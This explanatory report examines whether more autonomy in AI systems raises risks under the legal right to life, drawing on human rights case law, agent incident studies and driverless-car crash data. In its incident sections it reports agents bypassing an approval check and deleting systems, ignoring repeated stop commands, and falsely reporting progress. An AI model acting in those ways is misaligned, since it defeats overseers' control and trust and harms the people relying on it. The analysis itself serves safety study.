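# Does More Autonomy in AI Systems Raise the Risk to the Right to Life?

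## What does the right to life protect, and what is a degree of autonomy?

The human right to life bars states from killing people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people's lives by law. *Right to Life, Liberty and Security of Persons* (Stahl et al., 2023) cites a United Nations count in which 77 per cent of the world's constitutions include this right. An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person deciding each step. Some cars drive themselves, some weapons can find and attack a target after launch, and some software agents carry out long chains of tasks on computer networks while nobody watches.

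Human rights bodies and legal scholars often argue that the more AI systems do without people, the more they endanger human life. That claim conflates a question of fact (do more people die?) with a question of law (does a death, or a danger of death, breach the right to life?). The answers can differ, because a machine may cause fewer deaths than a human operator but still cause some unlawful ones, or cause more deaths through accidents for which no state is legally responsible. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, observes that writing on AI and human rights has mostly dealt with topics such as privacy, free expression and discrimination, although AI systems can both uphold and endanger the right to life.

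### What states must do

Most legal discussion of AI and the right to life starts from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Both require the law to protect everyone's right to life. Article 6 also prohibits arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. Article 2 bans intentional killing and lists the few purposes, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, for which force that kills may be lawful if it is absolutely necessary. Both treaties bind states, so a company cannot breach them. When a company's machine kills someone, the question under these treaties is what the state did, or failed to do, about the danger.

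The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) is the fullest modern reading of Article 6. The Committee is the group of independent experts that monitors the Covenant. Its general comments set out what it takes an article to require, but they do not bind states as the treaty does. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in the Diallo case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that it did not have to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it great weight. Governments have sometimes rejected the Committee's readings outright. By contrast, a state that loses a case at the European Court of Human Rights must carry out the final judgment.

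The most obvious duty is not to kill arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee defines a deprivation of life as "intentional or otherwise foreseeable and preventable life-terminating harm or injury" that results from an act or an omission. Article 6 therefore covers an unintended death caused by a machine if the officials who put it into service could have foreseen and prevented the death. The definition excludes a death that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

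Even a deliberate killing may be lawful. The Committee gives the example of self-defence, which is lawful only if the attacker threatens imminent death or serious injury, other means have failed or are plainly inadequate, and the defender uses no more force than the threat requires and directs it only at the attacker. Article 6 prohibits arbitrary killing. A killing that national law authorises may still be arbitrary because it was unnecessary, disproportionate or unjust, or because the procedure behind it lacked predictability or due process. In war, killing that complies with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is generally not arbitrary.

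States also have a duty to protect life, which is the relevant duty for most civilian uses of AI. The Human Rights Committee calls it an obligation of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private persons and companies, as long as the measures do not burden the state disproportionately. The comment's examples include private transport companies and private hospitals, which states must supervise continuously. A state must also legislate so that companies based on its territory act consistently with Article 6 where their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. On this reading, a government that hosts an AI developer could not ignore foreseeable deaths in other countries.

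The duty to protect does not favour human operators as such. The Committee lists pervasive traffic and industrial accidents among the conditions in society that states should address, and it wants states to draw up contingency plans for disasters, including massive cyberattacks on essential services. If driverless cars reduced road deaths, the duty would give a government a reason to allow them. Stahl et al. make the general point that anyone judging the risks of using AI has to weigh them against the risks of not using it.

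Thirdly, the Human Rights Committee requires states to investigate any potentially unlawful death that officials know or should know about. The inquiry must be independent, prompt and thorough, and should normally be criminal. It should examine senior officials' responsibility for what their subordinates did, and establish why the authorities targeted particular people and what procedures they used. The duty also applies when potentially lethal force created a serious risk of death but everyone survived. If an autonomous system kills someone, investigators have to identify the people who chose it, set its limits and switched it on. A state that kept no usable record of why the system fired could fail in this duty even if the killing was lawful.

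In paragraph 65 of the comment, the Committee applies all this to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It writes that developing such weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is first clear that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant international law.

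For autonomous weapons, the Committee sets a condition and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use them. This is weaker than a ban, though people sometimes cite the paragraph as one. In the next paragraph, by contrast, the Committee states categorically that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. On autonomous weapons, it does not say who must supply the proof or how, and it does not claim that such weapons kill more people than soldiers do.

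### How serious must a risk be?

Every society involves some risk to life, so the duty to protect life must begin at some level of risk above zero. *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the classic statement of where that duty begins. A teacher named Paget-Lewis had formed a disturbing attachment to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school shared its concerns with the police in five meetings in the spring of 1987. Over the following months, someone repeatedly vandalised the Osman family's home and property, and Paget-Lewis made several ominous remarks about what he might do. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

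The family argued that the police had missed repeated warnings. The judges held that authorities breach Article 2 if they knew or ought to have known that another person's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avert it. They rejected the British government's more lenient standard, under which only gross negligence or wilful disregard would count. But they also held that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police.

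The family lost on the facts. The judges found no violation of Article 2, although the police had known about Paget-Lewis for a year before he killed a man. A psychiatrist had examined him three times and found no mental illness, no evidence tied him to the vandalism, and his threats did not clearly point at the Osmans. The judges considered what the police could have known at each stage, rather than reasoning backwards from the shooting.

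Conversely, a state can violate the right to life without anyone proving that a person died of its failure. *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned the countryside around Naples and Caserta, where criminal groups, businesses and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. Much of the waste was hazardous. The area, which Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi or "Land of Fires", includes ninety municipalities and about 2.9 million people. The authorities had known of the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates to them in 1996.

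The judges did not require proof of a scientific link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness, though Italy argued that nobody had shown one. They held that Article 2 also covers people who survive, if there clearly was a risk to their lives. The risk must be "real", meaning a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, and "imminent", which involves closeness in space and time. People who had lived for years amid continuous and unavoidable pollution met both conditions.

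The judges added that uncertainty about the danger's exact effect on each person did not remove Italy's duty, because the general danger had long been known and part of the duty was to investigate it. Otherwise a state could delay its inquiries and then use the resulting lack of knowledge as a defence. Italy first had to map and assess the contamination, and then manage any risk it found.

*A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) reports that the judges found the violation unanimously. According to Strasbourg Observers, a blog that follows the court, this was the first pollution case in which they found a breach of Article 2, and they did so by applying standards on diligence and causation from earlier environmental cases under Article 8, the right to private and family life.

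Neither case involved a machine, so applying them to AI takes some inference. *Osman* protects identifiable people from a known would-be killer. It would fit a warning that a particular person was using an AI system to plan a murder, but it fits badly where a product slightly raises the risk to every passer-by. *Cannavacciuolo* looks closer to the second situation because it involved many private sources of danger, a large population and uncertain causes. The comparison is still limited, because the judges described unregulated toxic dumping as inherently dangerous and had evidence that officials had known about the problem for decades. A new driving system that has passed some form of approval has neither feature, and states keep a wide choice of means in technically difficult fields.

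Neither judgment sets a numerical threshold for risk. A small statistical increase in the chance of a fatal crash would probably fall short of a "real and imminent" risk, even if it meant several extra deaths a year across a whole country. A specific defect that engineers had reported and a regulator had ignored might well qualify before it had killed anyone. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that, in the European court's consistent case law, a state's positive duties arise when its authorities know or ought to have known of the risk of harm. By the reasoning in the Italian case, a government that allowed unfamiliar systems to operate among the public and then collected no data on what they did would have difficulty arguing that it had not known of the risk.

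### Autonomy, capability and power

Autonomy has no settled legal definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Sancin quotes this widely used definition, under which AI systems differ in their "levels of autonomy", but it includes no scale for those levels.

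*Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) begins by distinguishing automated from autonomous activity. Cruise control is automated, since it holds a car's speed while the driver supervises and remains in active control. An autonomous vehicle can make decisions without input from a driver, and may have no driver at all. There are many intermediate cases, so it makes more sense to speak of a *degree* of autonomy, meaning how much a system does, for how long and over how wide an area, without a person deciding or being able to step in.

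Capability, unlike autonomy, is how well a system can do a task, whether or not anyone lets it do the task alone. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from only the rules, plays better than any human, but its moves affect only the board. Power is distinct from both, since it depends on what the people in charge permit. Chesterman reports that some military drones can find targets independently and some can suggest a target and an angle of attack, but the operator still decides whether to fire. If commanders changed that rule, the drone's degree of autonomy would jump while its capability stayed the same.

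The landmine is the clearest proof that autonomy doesn't require intelligence. Once soldiers have laid an anti-personnel mine, it works without any further human control, which makes it about as independent of its users as a weapon can be. Chesterman points out that it is not selective in its targeting. It goes off under a soldier, a farmer or a child, and nobody chooses the victim or the moment.

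Autonomy and capability are different, though discussions of AI tend to treat them as one thing. A mine that could reliably tell a child from a soldier would be more capable and no less autonomous, and it would presumably kill fewer civilians. In practice, the two tend to rise together because people delegate more to systems that perform better. So if deaths rise or fall after a company releases a system that is both more capable and more autonomous, it is impossible to tell from the totals alone which change was responsible.

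### What a degree is made of

The degree of autonomy has several components, and they can move in different directions.

One is the set of functions that people hand over, some of which matter far more for life than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Chesterman cites, considers selecting and attacking targets to be the functions that matter in a weapon, and leaves aside movement and navigation. A drone that flies itself to a location and then waits for orders does a lot on its own, but it doesn't select or attack targets on its own.

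Another component of autonomy is how long a system runs unattended. The person who starts it judges conditions at that moment, and the longer it runs, the more those conditions can change. The area it operates in matters for a similar reason. A person can check who is in a fenced yard, but cannot know everything a machine will meet over a city or open sea.

Lastly, a person's ability to intervene depends on whether they can see what is happening, understand it, and stop it before the harm is done. A stop button is useful only if the person has a reason to press it and enough time to do so.

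Two of Chesterman's examples show that these components can vary independently. Close-in weapon systems, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, destroy missiles and aircraft that are about to hit a ship. They perform every step from detection to firing automatically, but only close to the ship. Newer long-range anti-ship missiles take targeting parameters at launch, then search for and identify enemy warships within them. Such a missile covers far more area than a Phalanx but flies for hours at most, whereas a landmine can remain active in one spot for years.

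Which of the three systems is the most autonomous depends on how one weighs time against area and functions. One system is clearly more autonomous than another only when it is at least as free on every component and freer on at least one. Otherwise "more autonomy" is an incomplete description, and so is any claim about how more autonomy affects the risk of death. For example, there is no reason to expect that extending a robot's patrol from one hour to ten would have the same effect on that risk as removing its supervisor.

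### In, on and off the loop

The most common shorthand covers only one of these components, the ability to intervene. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves each action, *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it, and *off the loop* when no person can intervene in time. Chesterman uses "over" and "out of" instead of "on" and "off", and he loosely matches the terms to the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from level zero to level five.

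These terms are useful, but they describe only the formal arrangement. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel whose job was to take over if necessary. She was formally on the loop, but police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television show on a streaming service. Chesterman comments that people who are not actively engaged in a task are unlikely to maintain for long the attention that an emergency demands.

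The same can happen with office decisions. An algorithm may only propose decisions, with an official signing each one, but if the official rarely questions the proposals, the system effectively decides and the official is in the loop only in name. Speed can also weaken human control without any change to the software or the rules. A supervisor who can stop one action a minute is no longer on the loop in practice once the system takes a hundred a minute. The label "human-supervised" is therefore of little use unless we also know how often the supervisor has to act, on what information, and in how many seconds.

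People can also control a system by setting limits before they switch it on, such as where it may go, how long it may run and what it may treat as a target. The loop terms don't cover these limits. For example, a machine that nobody can stop is off the loop, but it threatens hardly anyone if it can only operate for thirty seconds inside an empty test range.

### Three kinds of objection

Chesterman's typology separates three objections to autonomy, each typical of a different setting. He argues that it is a mistake to treat autonomy as a single quality that raises a single problem. Driverless vehicles raise the problem of managing the risk of a new technology, which means keeping road users safe and deciding who pays when something goes wrong. Autonomous weapons raise a moral objection, because many people hold that a machine should not make an intentional life-and-death decision however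 well it performs. Algorithms that public authorities use to decide people's rights and obligations raise a question of legitimacy, which is whether an authority may delegate a power that the public gave it.

This classification of worries helps identify what sort of evidence could answer an objection, though it cannot be used to tell which of two systems is more autonomous. Good accident statistics can do much to settle an argument about risk management. They are much less useful for answering someone who thinks no machine should ever choose to kill a person, and almost irrelevant to the complaint that an official had no authority to delegate the decision. The right to life involves all three concerns. A police force that gave a machine the power to shoot would have to explain how often the machine hit the wrong person, why a machine should be killing anyone, and who had allowed the officers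 to hand over a decision that the law had entrusted to them.

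## Why might more autonomy mean more danger to life?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes before anyone gets hurt. If the machine works with less human involvement, people will presumably catch fewer, so more people will die where mistakes can kill. This argument concerns the number of deaths, and it bears on the legal right to life mainly through the state's duty to protect life.

### Two papers against full autonomy

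In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people increase as users hand over control. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and write about AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The paper ranks systems by how much of their operation the model controls.

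| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths that developers wrote | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to feed into it | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
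| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing, by design |

This scale doesn't measure how long a system runs, how large an area it covers or whether anybody can stop it. Under the table's wording, an agent that writes and runs its own code is at the top level even if it runs for one minute on an isolated computer while its user watches. A landmine isn't on the scale because it has no model in it.

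To find out what was at stake at each level of autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They identified fourteen recurring values in these sources, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy, safety and trust. They then judged how more autonomy would affect each value, and found three patterns. An *inherent* risk, such as a language model's tendency to state falsehoods, comes from the underlying model and exists at every level. In a *countervailing* relationship, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For example, an accurate agent saves its user time, but a chain of errors can take longer to correct than the task would have taken. An *amplified* risk is an existing weakness that autonomy makes worse. Some values fit more than one pattern.

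They class safety as an amplified risk because steps that look safe one by one may combine harmfully, and because an agent might devise a process that gets round a guardrail. If the guardrail was there to prevent deaths, as in autonomous surgery or a missile system, people could die. They also accept that robots may save lives by defusing bombs or working in hazardous factories, which looks like a reason to call the relationship countervailing. In their defence, a remote-controlled robot can also defuse a bomb, so that benefit may owe little to autonomy.

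"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence that a human check can prevent a catastrophe, but a single case doesn't show how often people catch such errors.

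*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. It uses a three-level scheme from 1990, in which a system pursues objectives that people set at the first level, adapts to changes in its environment at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. The paper calls AI fully autonomous if it reaches the third level without responsible human oversight.

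Several of their twelve arguments, such as job losses, have little to do with killing. More relevant are the arguments that agents may evade human control, attackers may corrupt training data, and users may stop checking a system's output. They also warn of an existential threat, a claim that needs its own evidence. Their most numerical argument uses a count of AI incidents in the international media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to over 600 after February 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. The count is weak support because it isn't adjusted for how much people were using AI, journalists had become far more interested in the subject, and ChatGPT at the time mostly answered questions.

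Adewumi and colleagues also reply to six counterarguments:

- People are a bottleneck, so removing them would speed up progress. They answer that this would make people redundant and reduce human autonomy.
- Developers could make AI friendly to humanity from the start. They answer that developers already try, and that the training they use for this has produced faults of its own, such as flattery.
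- Companies have safety procedures. These are welcome, they reply, but guarantee nothing.
- Agents may learn to cooperate with people. An agent that can change its goals would still need somebody to make sure that the new ones don't conflict with the old.
- A truly autonomous being would be ethical, a view that descends from Kant. They point out that humans are supposed to be autonomous and still fight wars.
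- Full autonomy is impossible. They cite recent experiments in which models appeared to change their goals.

A machine might kill fewer people than the person it replaces. This counterargument matters most for the right to life, but it gets little space. Adewumi and colleagues mention the belief that robots could follow ethical principles better than humans, and reply that AI picks up human faults and that rules conflict. Their reply may be true, but it includes no comparison of how often machines and people make fatal mistakes.

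### A model of the argument

The argument is easier to test as a formula:

D = N × p × (1 − c) × s

D is the expected number of deaths. N is the number of decisions a system makes, p is the chance that a decision contains a dangerous error, c is the share of those errors that a person catches in time, and s is the average number of deaths per uncaught error.

As an invented example, suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1 per cent of them contain a dangerous error. A supervisor catches 80 per cent of these errors, and each one that gets through kills one person. Of the 100 dangerous errors, 20 get through and 20 people die. If the company removes the supervisor and changes nothing else, all 100 errors get through and 100 people die. So the argument is right as long as everything else stays the same and the supervisor does more good than harm.

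Other factors rarely stay the same. Suppose the company improves the system before removing the supervisor, and p falls to 0.1 per cent. Then 10 people die, half as many as under supervision. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.2 per cent, because dangerous errors used to get past the supervisor at that rate. Any unsupervised system with a lower error rate is safer per decision than the old supervised system.

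But a system that needs no supervisor is cheaper, so people may use it more. If it makes ten times as many decisions, deaths return to 100. That is five times as many as under supervision, even though each decision is half as dangerous.

Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what the 90,000 extra decisions replaced. If people would otherwise have made them, with a 0.2 per cent chance of killing somebody each time, they would have caused 180 deaths where the machine caused 90. If nobody would have made them, the machine added 90 deaths. The formula gives the same result in both cases. It also leaves out errors that people add by intervening, and it counts every death alike, whether or not a state could have foreseen and prevented it.

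### Fewer checks and less time

Most of the proposed mechanisms change one of the terms in the formula. Most obviously, autonomy lowers c because people check on the system less often.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases. They coded 453 as low autonomy, where the user took part in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent led and acted by itself between points of human involvement. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels but in different forms. A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake.

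In one case, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but the agent had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed this check. The agent's fix was to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Speed can have the same effect even when somebody is watching. Another coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. An AI alignment director at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the process, more than 200 emails were gone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of them involved high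 autonomy.

Those figures describe what people reported, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the sizes of the groups. These agents also caused loss of data, not loss of life. Some of the deaths in the collection involved systems with very little autonomy. In one case, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to an address given to him by a chatbot that had insisted it was real.

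Autonomy may also raise s, the harm done by each uncaught error. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, treats this as a design rule. When an agent that can only advise goes wrong, it wastes engineers' time or misleads them, while one that can change the network may make an unsafe change that engineers are slow to reverse. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, gives an example closer to physical danger. A programmer can undo a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository, but nobody can undo the commands an agent has sent to an industrial chemical process. Someone has to catch a potentially fatal error before it takes effect, because correcting it afterwards cannot undo a death.

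### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps without error about 90 per cent of the time. For 69 steps, the chance is just under half. An agent that works alone for longer therefore has more opportunities to fail, even though it is no worse at any single step. If one "decision" in the formula means a whole task, p rises.

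The calculation assumes that no one notices an error and corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents notice and correct errors, using records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The first fault appeared at a median of 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

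In one example, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

A person who read the log halfway through the run might have caught many of these errors. That supports the argument for oversight, but a language model did the annotation. The researchers also included only failed runs, so the study can't be used to estimate how often agents notice their mistakes and recover.

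Researchers disagree about how quickly the danger grows with time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled human. They estimated that the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are a sixth to a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task might explain such data. This would mean that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

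If the risk per minute were constant, the 80 per cent length would be only about a third of the 50 per cent length, so the measured curve is flatter than the rule predicts. In 2026 Ord revised his view and concluded that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish this either. If some tasks are easy and others are hard, and the risk per minute is constant within each, the combined curve will still flatten because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones. Even a risk that rises during every task could produce the same curve.

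Zhao's solution is to measure how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task. In an earlier data set, repeated runs by five leading models were evidence against a risk that stays level or falls, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In a later data set, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. So it remains unclear whether the danger doubles, more than doubles, or less than doubles when an agent works alone for twice as long. Failing at a software task is also different from making a dangerous error, so these curves don't show a death rate.

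### Scale and copies

The number of actions a system takes, N, can grow enormously once nobody has to approve each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can behave safely in a small test and still give out dangerous information once it answers billions of requests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million queries. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour, but a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such behaviours for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

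A system can operate at large scale with little autonomy, as when a chatbot that only gives advice answers a billion questions. But if a person must approve every action, the system can take only as many actions in a day as that person can get through, which limits the damage as well as the usefulness.

A thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a thousand people doing the same job make different mistakes at different times. Shared mistakes bunch deaths together, even if p, and so the expected number of deaths, stays the same. There might be no deaths for years and then hundreds in a day, before anyone has worked out what is wrong. However, engineers who find the fault in one copy can correct it in all of them. The legal position changes too, since a regulator that learns of a dangerous fault in one copy can hardly claim not to have known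 about the rest.

Similar systems also make poor supervisors for one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. Ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be right or wrong together. At the correlation measured between different models, ten agents would still be worth only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

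*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency on a larger scale. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how independent a group of models is. A company that replaces a human supervisor with a second AI system should not assume that c stays the same.

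### Unfamiliar situations

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and their performance on familiar cases doesn't reliably predict what they will do in unfamiliar ones. More autonomy can make this more dangerous, because a system that runs for longer or over a wider area will meet more situations its designers didn't foresee, and there may be nobody present to notice that something is odd.

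There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others. Some new risks from automated vehicles can emerge only after the vehicles go on sale, according to work cited by Adewumi and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still seemed to struggle in "messier" environments, where they get no clear feedback or have to look for information.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports on attempts to reproduce agent incidents under controlled conditions. In the transcripts, the agent took the harmful step to complete the user's task and did not recognise the hazard. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, it had already read an output that showed the hazard. Whether an incident recurred depended mostly on the environment and the task, and much less on the model. This suggests a safety record from one setting may be a poor guide to another. People also misjudge unfamiliar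 situations, so the mechanism shows that autonomy is dangerous only where the person would have done better than the machine.

### Separating autonomy from capability

None of this shows that deaths rise with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues classify values and make reasoned judgements about them, but they do not measure deaths. Their paper gives good reasons to expect a danger but no way to estimate its size.

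*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports about AI agents and similar systems. In 336 of them, a system based on generative AI had itself acted. Among those 336, somebody suffered a real consequence (lost data or worse) in 8 per cent of reports about assistants, 8 per cent for systems that needed approval before acting, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones.

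This looks like strong confirmation, but Kumar and colleagues explain why it isn't. Of the 83 reports about assistants, 76 came from researchers who had found a weakness or demonstrated an attack, usually before anyone was harmed. More than half of the reports about fully autonomous systems described attacks in real use or spontaneous failures, which enter the records mainly because they did harm. When the researchers adjusted the whole catalogue for this difference, the shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, and the trend largely disappeared. Some of the groups were too small for even that adjustment to be reliable. The registry also has no record of how many systems were running without incident, so it can't give a rate. (The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

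A deeper problem is that autonomy tends to rise with capability, and also with power, because companies give better systems more access. A new agent might do more harm than the old one only because someone gave it access to the main database.

Common measures of autonomy make this worse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight. A system can therefore move up the scale either by gaining new skills or by operating with less oversight.

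Since 2025 several researchers have tried to measure the two separately. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They show how a developer could give the user any of these roles without changing the agent's model, tools or environment. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspect the code that runs an agent and score its potential impact and the oversight built into it. They do this without running the agent, which avoids the danger of testing a risky system.

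Zheng and colleagues rate an agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. A reviewer assesses capability first, then sets permission by considering the possible consequences, whether people can reverse them and who would be accountable. In one example, a data-engineering agent scored highly on capability but received a lower level of permission. The two scales are still linked, because an agent's capability sets an upper limit on its autonomy. This rule is sensible for safety, but records from companies that follow it would contain few incapable systems with a lot of freedom, and researchers need those cases to separate the effect of autonomy from that of capability.

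### What evidence would settle it

The best test would take one system and one job, vary only the level of supervision, and assign cases to each level at random. Researchers would count deaths per mile driven or per patient treated, including any that supervisors caused. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes a small, similar experiment in which simulated software agents work on a database with low, medium or high autonomy. The experiment measures failures, broken constraints and recoveries. Because the simulation poses no risk to life, the same design would need to be applied to tasks with physical consequences.

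The claim would gain strong support if deaths per unit of use rose when people kept the same model but let the system run longer, cover a wider area, perform another function or work without a supervisor. Each change would need its own test, and the pattern would have to appear in several fields. The claim that autonomy always raises the danger would be false if removing the supervisor did not raise deaths in even one well-measured field. The weaker claim that autonomy usually raises the danger could still be true despite a few such exceptions. To judge the effect on a whole population, researchers would also need to know how much more people used the system once it worked alone, and what they would have done otherwise.

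Deaths are too rare in most settings to measure this risk easily. If a system made three million independent decisions without killing anyone, researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it kills less than about once per million decisions. Most studies will have to count near misses and serious injuries instead, which is reasonable only if these rise and fall with deaths. That relationship may change when the human supervisor is removed, because a near miss is often an accident that someone stepped in to prevent.

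## What do road accidents show about different levels of autonomy?

Roads are the best place to study whether autonomy leads to more deaths, because police record serious crashes, governments estimate how far people drive, and cars with very different degrees of autonomy share the same streets. The records are fairly good on injuries involving driverless cars, much weaker on deaths, and weaker still on cars that steer themselves while a person supervises.

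### The six levels

SAE International, a standards body, publishes the scale of driving automation that most companies and regulators use. The scale sorts systems by how the car and the person share the driving.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver |
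| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Driver, all the time |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions and asks the driver to take over when it can't continue | System, with a driver ready to respond |
| 4 | Drives in a limited area or limited conditions, and stops safely without help if something goes wrong | System |
| 5 | Drives anywhere and at any time a human driver could | System |

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself down a motorway for an hour without a mistake, but the driver still has to watch the whole time for anything the system misses. At Level 4 nobody needs to watch, and the car may be empty.

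A higher level of autonomy doesn't mean better driving. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive itself, and a Level 4 shuttle could drive worse than an ordinary person. The level also depends on the car's design, so a prototype that engineers intend to run without a driver counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, although that person's job is much the same as a Level 2 driver's.

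### How often driverless cars crash

Most of the evidence on Level 4 comes from one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

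| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The bottom row is based on few events. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also reports fewer crashes that injured people outside the car, with 7 that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 65.

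These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters a great deal because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The researchers estimate a human injury rate of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are nearly equal.

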